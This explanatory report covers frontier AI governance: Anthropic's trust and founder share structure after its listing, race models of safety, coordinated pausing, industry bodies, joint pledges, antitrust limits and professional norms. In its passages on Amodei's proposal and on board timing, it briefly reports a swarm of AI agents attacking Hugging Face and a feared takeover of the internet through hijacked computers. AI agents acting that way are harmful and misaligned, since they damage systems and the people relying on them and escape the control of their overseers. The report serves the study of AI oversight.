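During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers describe the arrangement they had drafted for the company. Unlike OpenAI's, it would let a group of outsiders, over time, elect a majority of the directors.

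The trust is meant to have five members with no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

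Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion from the listing and related private sales, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). To sell shares to the public, it had to file a prospectus, a legal document for investors that set out who controls what.

The seven founders hold their own special share through a company named Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which leaves ordinary shareholders with at most 49.9%. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share. Any four founders who agree can therefore decide a general shareholder vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its structure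 could lead to decisions against their financial interests, including in the long term.

Most accounts state that the trust elects four of the seven directors. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three freely and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, whom it needs for a majority, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

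Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors on the nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board therefore made it easier for a founder to help choose who fills the seat that this power depends on.

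An empty board seat can affect control of a company as much as a contested one. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), describes the board in early October, before the listing. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, with the chief executive able to break most ties. For about five months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

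### What the trust can do, and who can end it

The trustees select directors and advise the board and the company's leaders, but they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. The Swiss business magazine Bilanz states in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can also stop company decisions, while NDTV Profit describes an authority that works only through the choice of directors. Anthropic's safety policy requires the trust's consent in one case, when the company justifies a risky step largely by pointing to equally dangerous rivals. Before the listing, loops also found that Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trustees time to act through their directors.

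Commentators disagree about how clearly the prospectus shows who can hold back a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

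Suppose the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to start a training run they considered reckless. If the company did not need their consent, they could ask the directors they elect to vote against the run, and could replace up to three who refused. They would need a fourth vote from the director in the seventh seat, whom they cannot remove without the nominating committee. The board would then have to instruct Dario Amodei, who is chief executive, a founder and a director, not to start the run, and be ready to dismiss him if he went ahead. The directors would be in much the same position as OpenAI's board in November 2023, opposing a popular leader whose staff own much of the company.

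The founders also have a way to end the trust. HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving it requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School sees a danger if the founders are united. He argues that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for further tests, founders and employees could join forces against the trustees and neutralise their control. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The threat alone might make trustees more cautious about opposing the founders.

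The balance will change as founders leave and their special share eventually expires. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace most of it in one annual election. This protects whoever controls the board at the time, whether or not they are careful.

### A veto for employees

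In all these arrangements, the people who build the models have little formal say. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to give them more. *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025) argues that developers constantly revise both what an AI system is for and how they build it. Employees see these choices first, while regulators see them late. Safety standards written for a fixed product, such as a car, do not suit this constant revision. She thinks protecting whistleblowers is not enough, partly because companies can offer departing staff generous payments in return for silence.

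Ferreras proposes adding a second chamber beside the board, made up of representatives chosen by the workers. The two chambers would together elect top management, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She compares a company that answers only to shareholders with a Britain governed by the House of Lords alone. Large German companies already give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the casting vote. A plan that every shareholder representative supported and every worker representative opposed would therefore pass in Germany but fail under Ferreras's proposal.

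Her case is strongest on information, since some workers in the chamber would know about a dangerous training run before any outside director did. It is weaker on motive, because she contrasts workers with investors who want the highest profit, but workers at frontier developers are often investors too. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of almost $44 million, although early staff probably own far more than recent recruits. OpenAI's staff also had equity at stake when they helped to restore Altman. If they had formed a second chamber in 2023, it might have vetoed his dismissal. Barring people with large holdings from the chamber would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the most experienced researchers.

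### Can it stop a run, learn in time and survive investors?

Any of these arrangements needs to apply to the decision that creates the danger, give the right people the facts early enough to act, and withstand opposition from those who lose money because of it.

| Arrangement | Can it stop a training run? | Does it learn in time? | Can investors remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | No, but it protects directors who choose to stop one | It gives directors no new information | Not alone: under Delaware law the board must first propose a change to the charter |
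| Control by a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Indirectly, by replacing the company's directors | Shared directors hear what managers tell the company's board | They have no vote over it, but in 2023 they helped to reverse its decision |
| Trust that appoints directors (Anthropic) | Usually only through directors, and it needs the nominating committee's consent to fill or empty one seat | It had a right to advance notice of some transfers before the listing | Not alone: all seven founders must agree |
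| Board safety committee (OpenAI) | Its explicit veto covers releases; it can also order changes to safety procedures | Only if managers or staff report the danger early | They do not appoint its members |
| Employee chamber (Ferreras's proposal) | Yes, if the run counts as a main strategic decision | Probably, because its members work on the models | Not alone, if the law protects it |

Time is a problem for all of them. No board could have voted to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it lasted, because OpenAI's staff had not yet recognised it. Directors can do more before a run starts, by setting conditions for it and letting on-call staff halt it without asking permission. They also need information that managers have not filtered, which is one reason to have internal audit report directly to the board.

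### Expertise, unused vetoes and competition

People chosen for their independence may not understand the technology. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, Shah praised the appointee's background in law, governance and international affairs. The directors on the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

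Directors do not need to be able to train a model, any more than hospital trustees need to be able to perform surgery, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving that a product is safe before selling it. But a director who cannot question a technical claim depends on whoever explains it, and at a frontier developer that is usually someone who wants the project to continue. A board can hire its own advisers or recruit specialists, as OpenAI's Foundation did with Christiano. However, many specialists have worked for the companies they would oversee or have friends there.

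A veto that nobody has used is also hard to interpret. Managers may never propose a reckless plan because they are sure the committee would block it, or the committee may be too weak to refuse anything. Suppose a strong committee would use its veto in one year out of ten and a weak one never would. A year without a veto is then 90% likely with the strong committee and certain with the weak one, so it is very weak evidence of which kind a company has. Records of plans that managers withdrew or changed after the committee questioned them would be much better evidence. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models, announced eleven days after its shares began trading, shows that a listed company can still choose to delay, but not whether the trust could have forced a delay on unwilling managers.

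A board that investors cannot control still faces competition. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to improve AI as the core of the company's business plan and warns that it would lose to competitors otherwise. He also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown unless the rest of the industry takes part.

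## The case for agreements among rival companies

People who favour joint restraint think most frontier developers would slow down if they could count on their rivals to do the same, but will not do so alone. On this view, developers need a joint commitment, such as a contract, a shared standard or an industry body that can punish its members.

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) blames competition for Anthropic's looser safety policy of February 2026 and for OpenAI's shortening of its pre-release safety tests.

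### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster.

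A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which makes its victory worth almost s − D. Overtaking pays when

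s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader sets its safety level above D/e, it gives the follower a reason to overtake, and it gains nothing by setting the level lower. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety level is min(1, D/e). Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result for teams that know one another's capabilities.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it loses and just under 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If enmity falls to 0.2 and the lead stays the same, the same ratio is 1 and the leader can maintain full safety. This improvement comes entirely from the change in the teams' attitude to each other, since the technology is the same in both cases.

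Companies can try to reduce the enmity between them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. A company that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to neglect safety in order to beat it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that danger tends to grow as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and about their own. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. Two teams that know neither capability both choose full safety. If one cut its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 60%, but it would be slightly worse off overall because each win would carry a 10% risk of disaster. When both capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of min(1, D/e),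 where D is its lead and e is enmity. Its safety then averages about 0.58 across all possible leads, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42%. Most of that risk comes from close races, since a leader that knows it is only 0.02 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.04.

This is a problem for companies that want to cooperate, because they can hardly check that a rival has slowed down without learning how far it has got. But teams in the model cannot make binding promises, so they can use what they learn only to race, whereas companies with an agreement could use it to enforce the agreement. Companies can also share safety methods without revealing who is ahead. The model has a single race with a single winner, while real developers release competing AI systems every few months, which gives them repeated chances to reward or punish one another.

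### When a company would keep its side

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked for the conditions that make cooperation more likely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five:

- **High trust:** each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** a company expects to gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
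- **Low advantage:** it gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- **Shared downside:** it expects to do badly if nobody cooperates.

A small example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a company values joint restraint at 5, holding back alone at 0, racing alone at 4, and both companies racing at 2. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 5p and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. A penalty that cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 lowers that threshold to one-half. But if racing alone were worth 6, the company would race even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

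The case for agreements depends heavily on which of these numbers is realistic. A company that values racing alone at 4 would slow down if the others did, and mainly needs reassurance. A company that values it at 6 might sign an agreement and then break it, so its rivals would need a way to monitor and penalize it. Public statements don't reveal which kind a company is, because both kinds would call for a joint slowdown.

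Askell and colleagues suggested that companies correct false beliefs about how hostile their rivals are, work together on safety research, open more of their work to oversight, and create rewards for meeting high standards. Joint research is the easiest of these to start, since a company loses little if its partner later leaves.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a specific procedure in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It ties a joint halt to the results of safety tests:

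1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to do so. In the second, developers sign an agreement that says when they must pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

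When OpenAI paused training in August 2026 over Astra's possible cyber abilities, no public agreement required its rivals to do anything. Under coordinated pausing, they would have received a warning and stopped work that could produce the same capability, so OpenAI's caution would not have put it at a disadvantage.

The procedure could also discourage good testing. A developer that searches hard for dangerous capabilities risks stopping its own work, while one that tests badly can carry on. A shared auditor would reduce this problem by applying the same tests to everyone. The warning itself is risky because it reveals that a capability is within reach, and a rival that does not intend to pause can use it as a guide. Somebody also has to define "related work". A narrow definition would let rivals continue much as before, while a broad one would let a single false alarm stop the whole industry.

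### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies already have a channel for such warnings. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Thomas notes that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it in April 2026. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and concerning capabilities.

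The Frontier Model Forum also runs working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security and on safety frameworks. It recently opened a shared framework on jailbreaks to public comment until 21 December 2026 (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). A shared method should help companies compare their findings. If one developer calls a jailbreak severe and another calls the same weakness minor, neither can learn much from the other's warnings.

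Members get warnings through the Forum but have no public duty to pause when they receive one. Thomas calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of self-regulatory organisation (an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can check or punish them). Membership is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a rule can leave, and the Forum has no legal authority or government supervision.

### Amodei's three steps

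In September 2026 the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company and its rivals should go beyond sharing warnings and slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development since the summer and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

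His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of AI development, which is why they come first. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

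He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, not to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but he objects to Amodei being the one to propose the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserves the companies' relative positions benefits the leader. Altman and Musk also supported the proposal, although their companies had less to gain from keeping Anthropic ahead.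 Still, an agreement among all the current leaders could benefit all of them while disadvantaging newcomers.

By the end of November Amodei was seeking legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes one of his proposals, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a stronger one. Companies could in principle agree to such a wait among themselves. It is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, because it has a start date, an end date and a specific use that the company must avoid.

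### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a new industry body. According to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July 2026 and gave FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, as an example. The three companies held several working-group meetings from July. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks the leading developers must create a standards body even if the US government does not support it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two.

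The companies first wanted a federal oversight body, but a draft executive order to create one stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) points to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

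The proposed authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. A company that chooses its own definition of an incident has some control over how many it reports, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates. Common reporting rules would address this problem.

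The working group has not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, but the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes it as a tiny office with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. FINRA has an annual budget of $1.3 billion, which comes from industry fees. An industry body could therefore pay for far more testing than the government does now, although the companies being tested would fund it.

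Membership is just as uncertain. Reports identify only the three founders as likely members. The planners do not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models (models that anyone can download and run) in the first round, but could include them once their models pass a capability threshold that the authority itself would set.

People being considered for the leadership include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Joe Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. 李 reports that the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Appointing Christiano would add expertise but sacrifice some independence, because he already helps oversee one of the members.

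Reports conflict on whether the authority has formally launched, but as of early December 2026 it is best treated as still in preparation, because the detailed accounts describe only a plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the original report on the authority's design, gives a target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. Neither it nor later reports name an appointed chief executive or a final list of members, and Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers. LaCasse's survey of new industry pledges, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December), does not mention a launch.

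The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. Every American brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade, and a federal regulator approves FINRA's rules. FINRA can fine a firm or bar it from the business. The proposed authority would have no government supervisor, and nothing in the published plan would require developers to join. At first, it would be more like the industry bodies that nuclear operators, chemical makers and airlines have formed, and the records of those bodies vary widely.

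### Three joint pledges

Companies signed three public pledges in about ten weeks while the authority was still only a plan. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports the terms of the Paris call.

| Pledge | Signatories | What companies promise | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with President Trump | Monitor models in training and use; have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee check the controls; meet regularly to set standards | None in the text; the Federal Trade Commission might act against a broken promise |
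| Paris call for AI safety and security (November 2026) | Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere; Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain | Allow some independent testing; give early warnings; shut down systems that go wrong; disclose capabilities and risks; follow common technical standards | Unclear |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Follow ten principles, among them human control, honesty, prudence and protection of the environment | Unclear |

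The Accord has the most detailed management duties. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so six companies could hire six auditors who check different things. LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one of the White House's deadlines.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, could punish companies that break these public promises. This would work best for specific duties. The FTC could easily establish whether a company had hired an auditor, but would find it much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses.

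The Paris call contains the strongest operational promise, to shut down systems that go wrong, but fewer of the leading companies have signed it. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China have not signed. The Dumfries House Principles are the broadest of the three, and a company could follow most of them without changing when it trains or releases a model. Microsoft signed the Principles but not the Accord, although its chief executive attended the White House meeting, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

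As reported, none of these pledges makes one company's restraint conditional on another's. The Accord makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces most of the text. The signatories set no limit on the speed of progress and don't agree on a test result that would make them all pause. The pledges may make careful work more common, but a company that wants to slow down still has no assurance that its rivals will too.

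### What competition law allows

Companies that want to give each other that assurance face a legal problem, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts rule the clearest violations, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, illegal without weighing any benefits. They judge most other agreements by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

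Much safety cooperation carries little antitrust risk. Companies can usually share information about software vulnerabilities, attacks and testing methods, and can write standards that any developer may use. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that they did not see antitrust law as an obstacle to properly designed sharing of cyber threat information. A company can also pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, because a decision taken alone is not an agreement.

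The risk grows when companies exchange commercial plans. A list of future release dates or the size of a rival's next training run could help them avoid competing. Agreements to delay releases or cap training would do the most to end a race, but they are riskier still because they resemble agreements to limit output.

A good motive may not protect an agreement among rival companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that an industry cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making a similar claim. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that their agreement covered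 only specific dangerous steps, but no court has ruled on a pause in AI development.

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fladgate reports that Amodei's proposal included a narrow antitrust waiver to let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", or building barriers to keep competitors out. Newcomers would have to meet any new rules that these companies had lobbied for.

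Ferguson could not have settled the matter alone, because state attorneys general and private companies could still sue even if the FTC promised not to act. Only Congress can create a full exemption. Thomas points out that FINRA can coordinate standards among more than 3,000 rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. A voluntary authority that copied FINRA's functions would not have that protection. Its founders could reduce the risk by publishing their standards, keeping commercial plans out of their meetings and letting each company set its own release dates, but those limits would rule out a joint slowdown.

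### Do companies already have reason to be careful?

Zuckerberg holds that developers already have good reason to move at a safe pace, which implies that they do not need a coordinated slowdown. A company whose model attacks its customers loses business, faces lawsuits and may lose the staff it most needs. But he supports some common rules, and called the White House Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

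Zuckerberg's view is consistent with the race model in some cases. In the model, a leader chooses full safety without any agreement when its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. He would therefore be right about a company that was far ahead, or one that did not much mind losing. But when several companies release comparable models within months of each other and compete for the same investors, leads are probably small and losing is expensive.

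A company also does not bear the whole cost of a disaster it causes. Thomas argues that developers will give too little weight to the legal damages they might owe, because a catastrophe would leave them unable to pay. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm, its owners could lose at most 15% of that amount. Ordinary commercial incentives work better for failures that customers notice and the company survives. They did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid.

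### Who gets shut out

Ferguson's worry about barriers applies to shared standards even without a waiver, because established companies can write rules that they already meet and newcomers cannot afford. Makers of steel electrical conduit, for example, filled a standards meeting with new members to vote against approving competing plastic conduit, which led to the 1988 Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*. 李 reports a similar concern that the planned AI authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-model developers with little say in its standards.

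Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of following safety rules would not be what keeps a newcomer out. He would also have a government agency approve the rules after public comment, so new companies could object. FINRA's history supports the need for outsiders. After a 1994 scandal in which Nasdaq dealers kept their margins high by avoiding certain price quotes, the federal regulator required more public representation on the boards of self-regulatory organisations.

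His argument about cost is fairly convincing for a company that trains frontier models and sells access to them. It does not resolve the difficulty for open models, whose developers cannot screen every user's requests or withdraw downloaded copies once they publish them. A standard that required either would rule out open release, however much money the developer had. A standard based on results, such as whether a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, would allow more methods, although a capable enough open model might fail that too.

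Exempting small and open developers would reduce the barrier, but it would also leave some competitors outside the agreement. This matters little while they are far behind, because members with a large lead can be careful without losing it. As an outsider gets closer, members have more reason to abandon the rules, so the authority would have to bring it into the agreement before it caught up. The authority could do this by setting the planned capability threshold well below the strongest current models. Without a law, though, a developer that crossed the threshold, including one in China, could still refuse to join.

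## The case for relying on staff and the profession

A company that stays out of every industry agreement still needs researchers to train its models. Few people can design or manage a frontier training run, and developers compete hard to hire them. These researchers often see a strange test result before any director or regulator does. They can refuse the work, report it or leave. People who rely on staff as the main check think developers' dependence on researchers gives those researchers power that managers cannot take away as easily as they can rewrite a safety policy.

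Staff and professions can use that power in four ways. A professional code or licence restrains people who would lose their careers by breaking it. A norm about what to publish works when the people who could publish a result agree that it is dangerous, and when few others can reproduce it. Collective pressure works when a company cannot quickly replace the people applying it and they know how many colleagues will join them. Reporting works when the report reaches someone willing to act and the person who made it keeps their job.

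### Codes and licences

The best-known code of ethics in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals that adopted the first version in 1972. ACM requires every member to commit to ethical conduct, but it offers the code as a basis for decisions, not an algorithm for making them. In its 2018 revision, ACM replaced the phrase "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles", partly because, as Communications of the ACM explains, the guidance is aspirational.

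In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects developers' decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 dilemmas, such as whether to take company data home on a personal drive, participants chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

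The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code (43%) were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it (38%).

This is fairly weak evidence that codes never work. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect of roughly 25 to 30 percentage points on a single question. Participants saw the code once, in an imaginary job, and the comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect. However, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*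 (2022) cites further research to support the view that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions.

Real cases may be more persuasive than principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the experiment had agreed to write the test-evading software, while 12 of the other 44 had. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not explain the result.

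Licensed professions have more power over their members because they can take away a person's licence to practise. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can expel a member, but that person can go on writing software because employers do not have to hire members. Licensing also protects an engineer who refuses to approve a design. If the law requires a licensed engineer's signature, a manager who wants to ignore the objection has to find another engineer who will risk their career by signing.

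The United States has tried licensing software engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued that state boards should regulate people who build critical software, such as systems for emergency dispatch and power grids. A licensing exam was first offered in 2013. It drew 81 candidates in five sittings, and NCEES, the council that prepares American engineering exams, decided to end it after April 2019. Most states let engineers work on their employer's products without a licence, so developers had little reason to take the exam.

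ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999, arguing that the field was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything. That objection is at least as strong for frontier AI, where specialists still disagree about how to show that a model is safe. A licensing body could start with duties that do not depend on resolving that disagreement, such as reporting test results honestly and refusing to run a dangerous test without monitoring. It would still need a law making the licence compulsory.

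### Norms on what to publish

Scientists have sometimes held back dangerous work when no law required it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Laboratories appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait.

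In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It later relaxed them as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. Competition soon put pressure on the rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified.

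Asilomar is the most ambitious precedent for AI researchers because it covered which experiments to run as well as what to share. But its scientists had advantages that AI researchers lack, since most worked in universities, one public funder paid for much of their research, and commercial competition had barely begun.

OpenAI tried a narrower kind of restraint with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two researchers from Brown University had released a copy of similar size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release gave others time to study the smaller versions, but it could not have kept a dangerous ability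 from others for much longer than the six months the copy took.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried to make authors think about harm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible bad effects. Authors could satisfy this with a few general sentences written after the research was complete. The next year the organisers dropped the separate statement and moved the question into a checklist.

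Frontier developers now withhold far more than any of these norms required. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety. Companies find it easy to withhold details when doing so also helps their business. A publication norm slows only the spread of an ability, so a company can follow it fully while training a dangerous model and using it internally.

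### Project Maven and the life of a concession

Staff can also press their employer to give up a project. In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter calling on Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. The signatories were only around 5% of the workforce, but they included people whose skills Google badly needed. In June the company told staff it would not renew the contract. Within days it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

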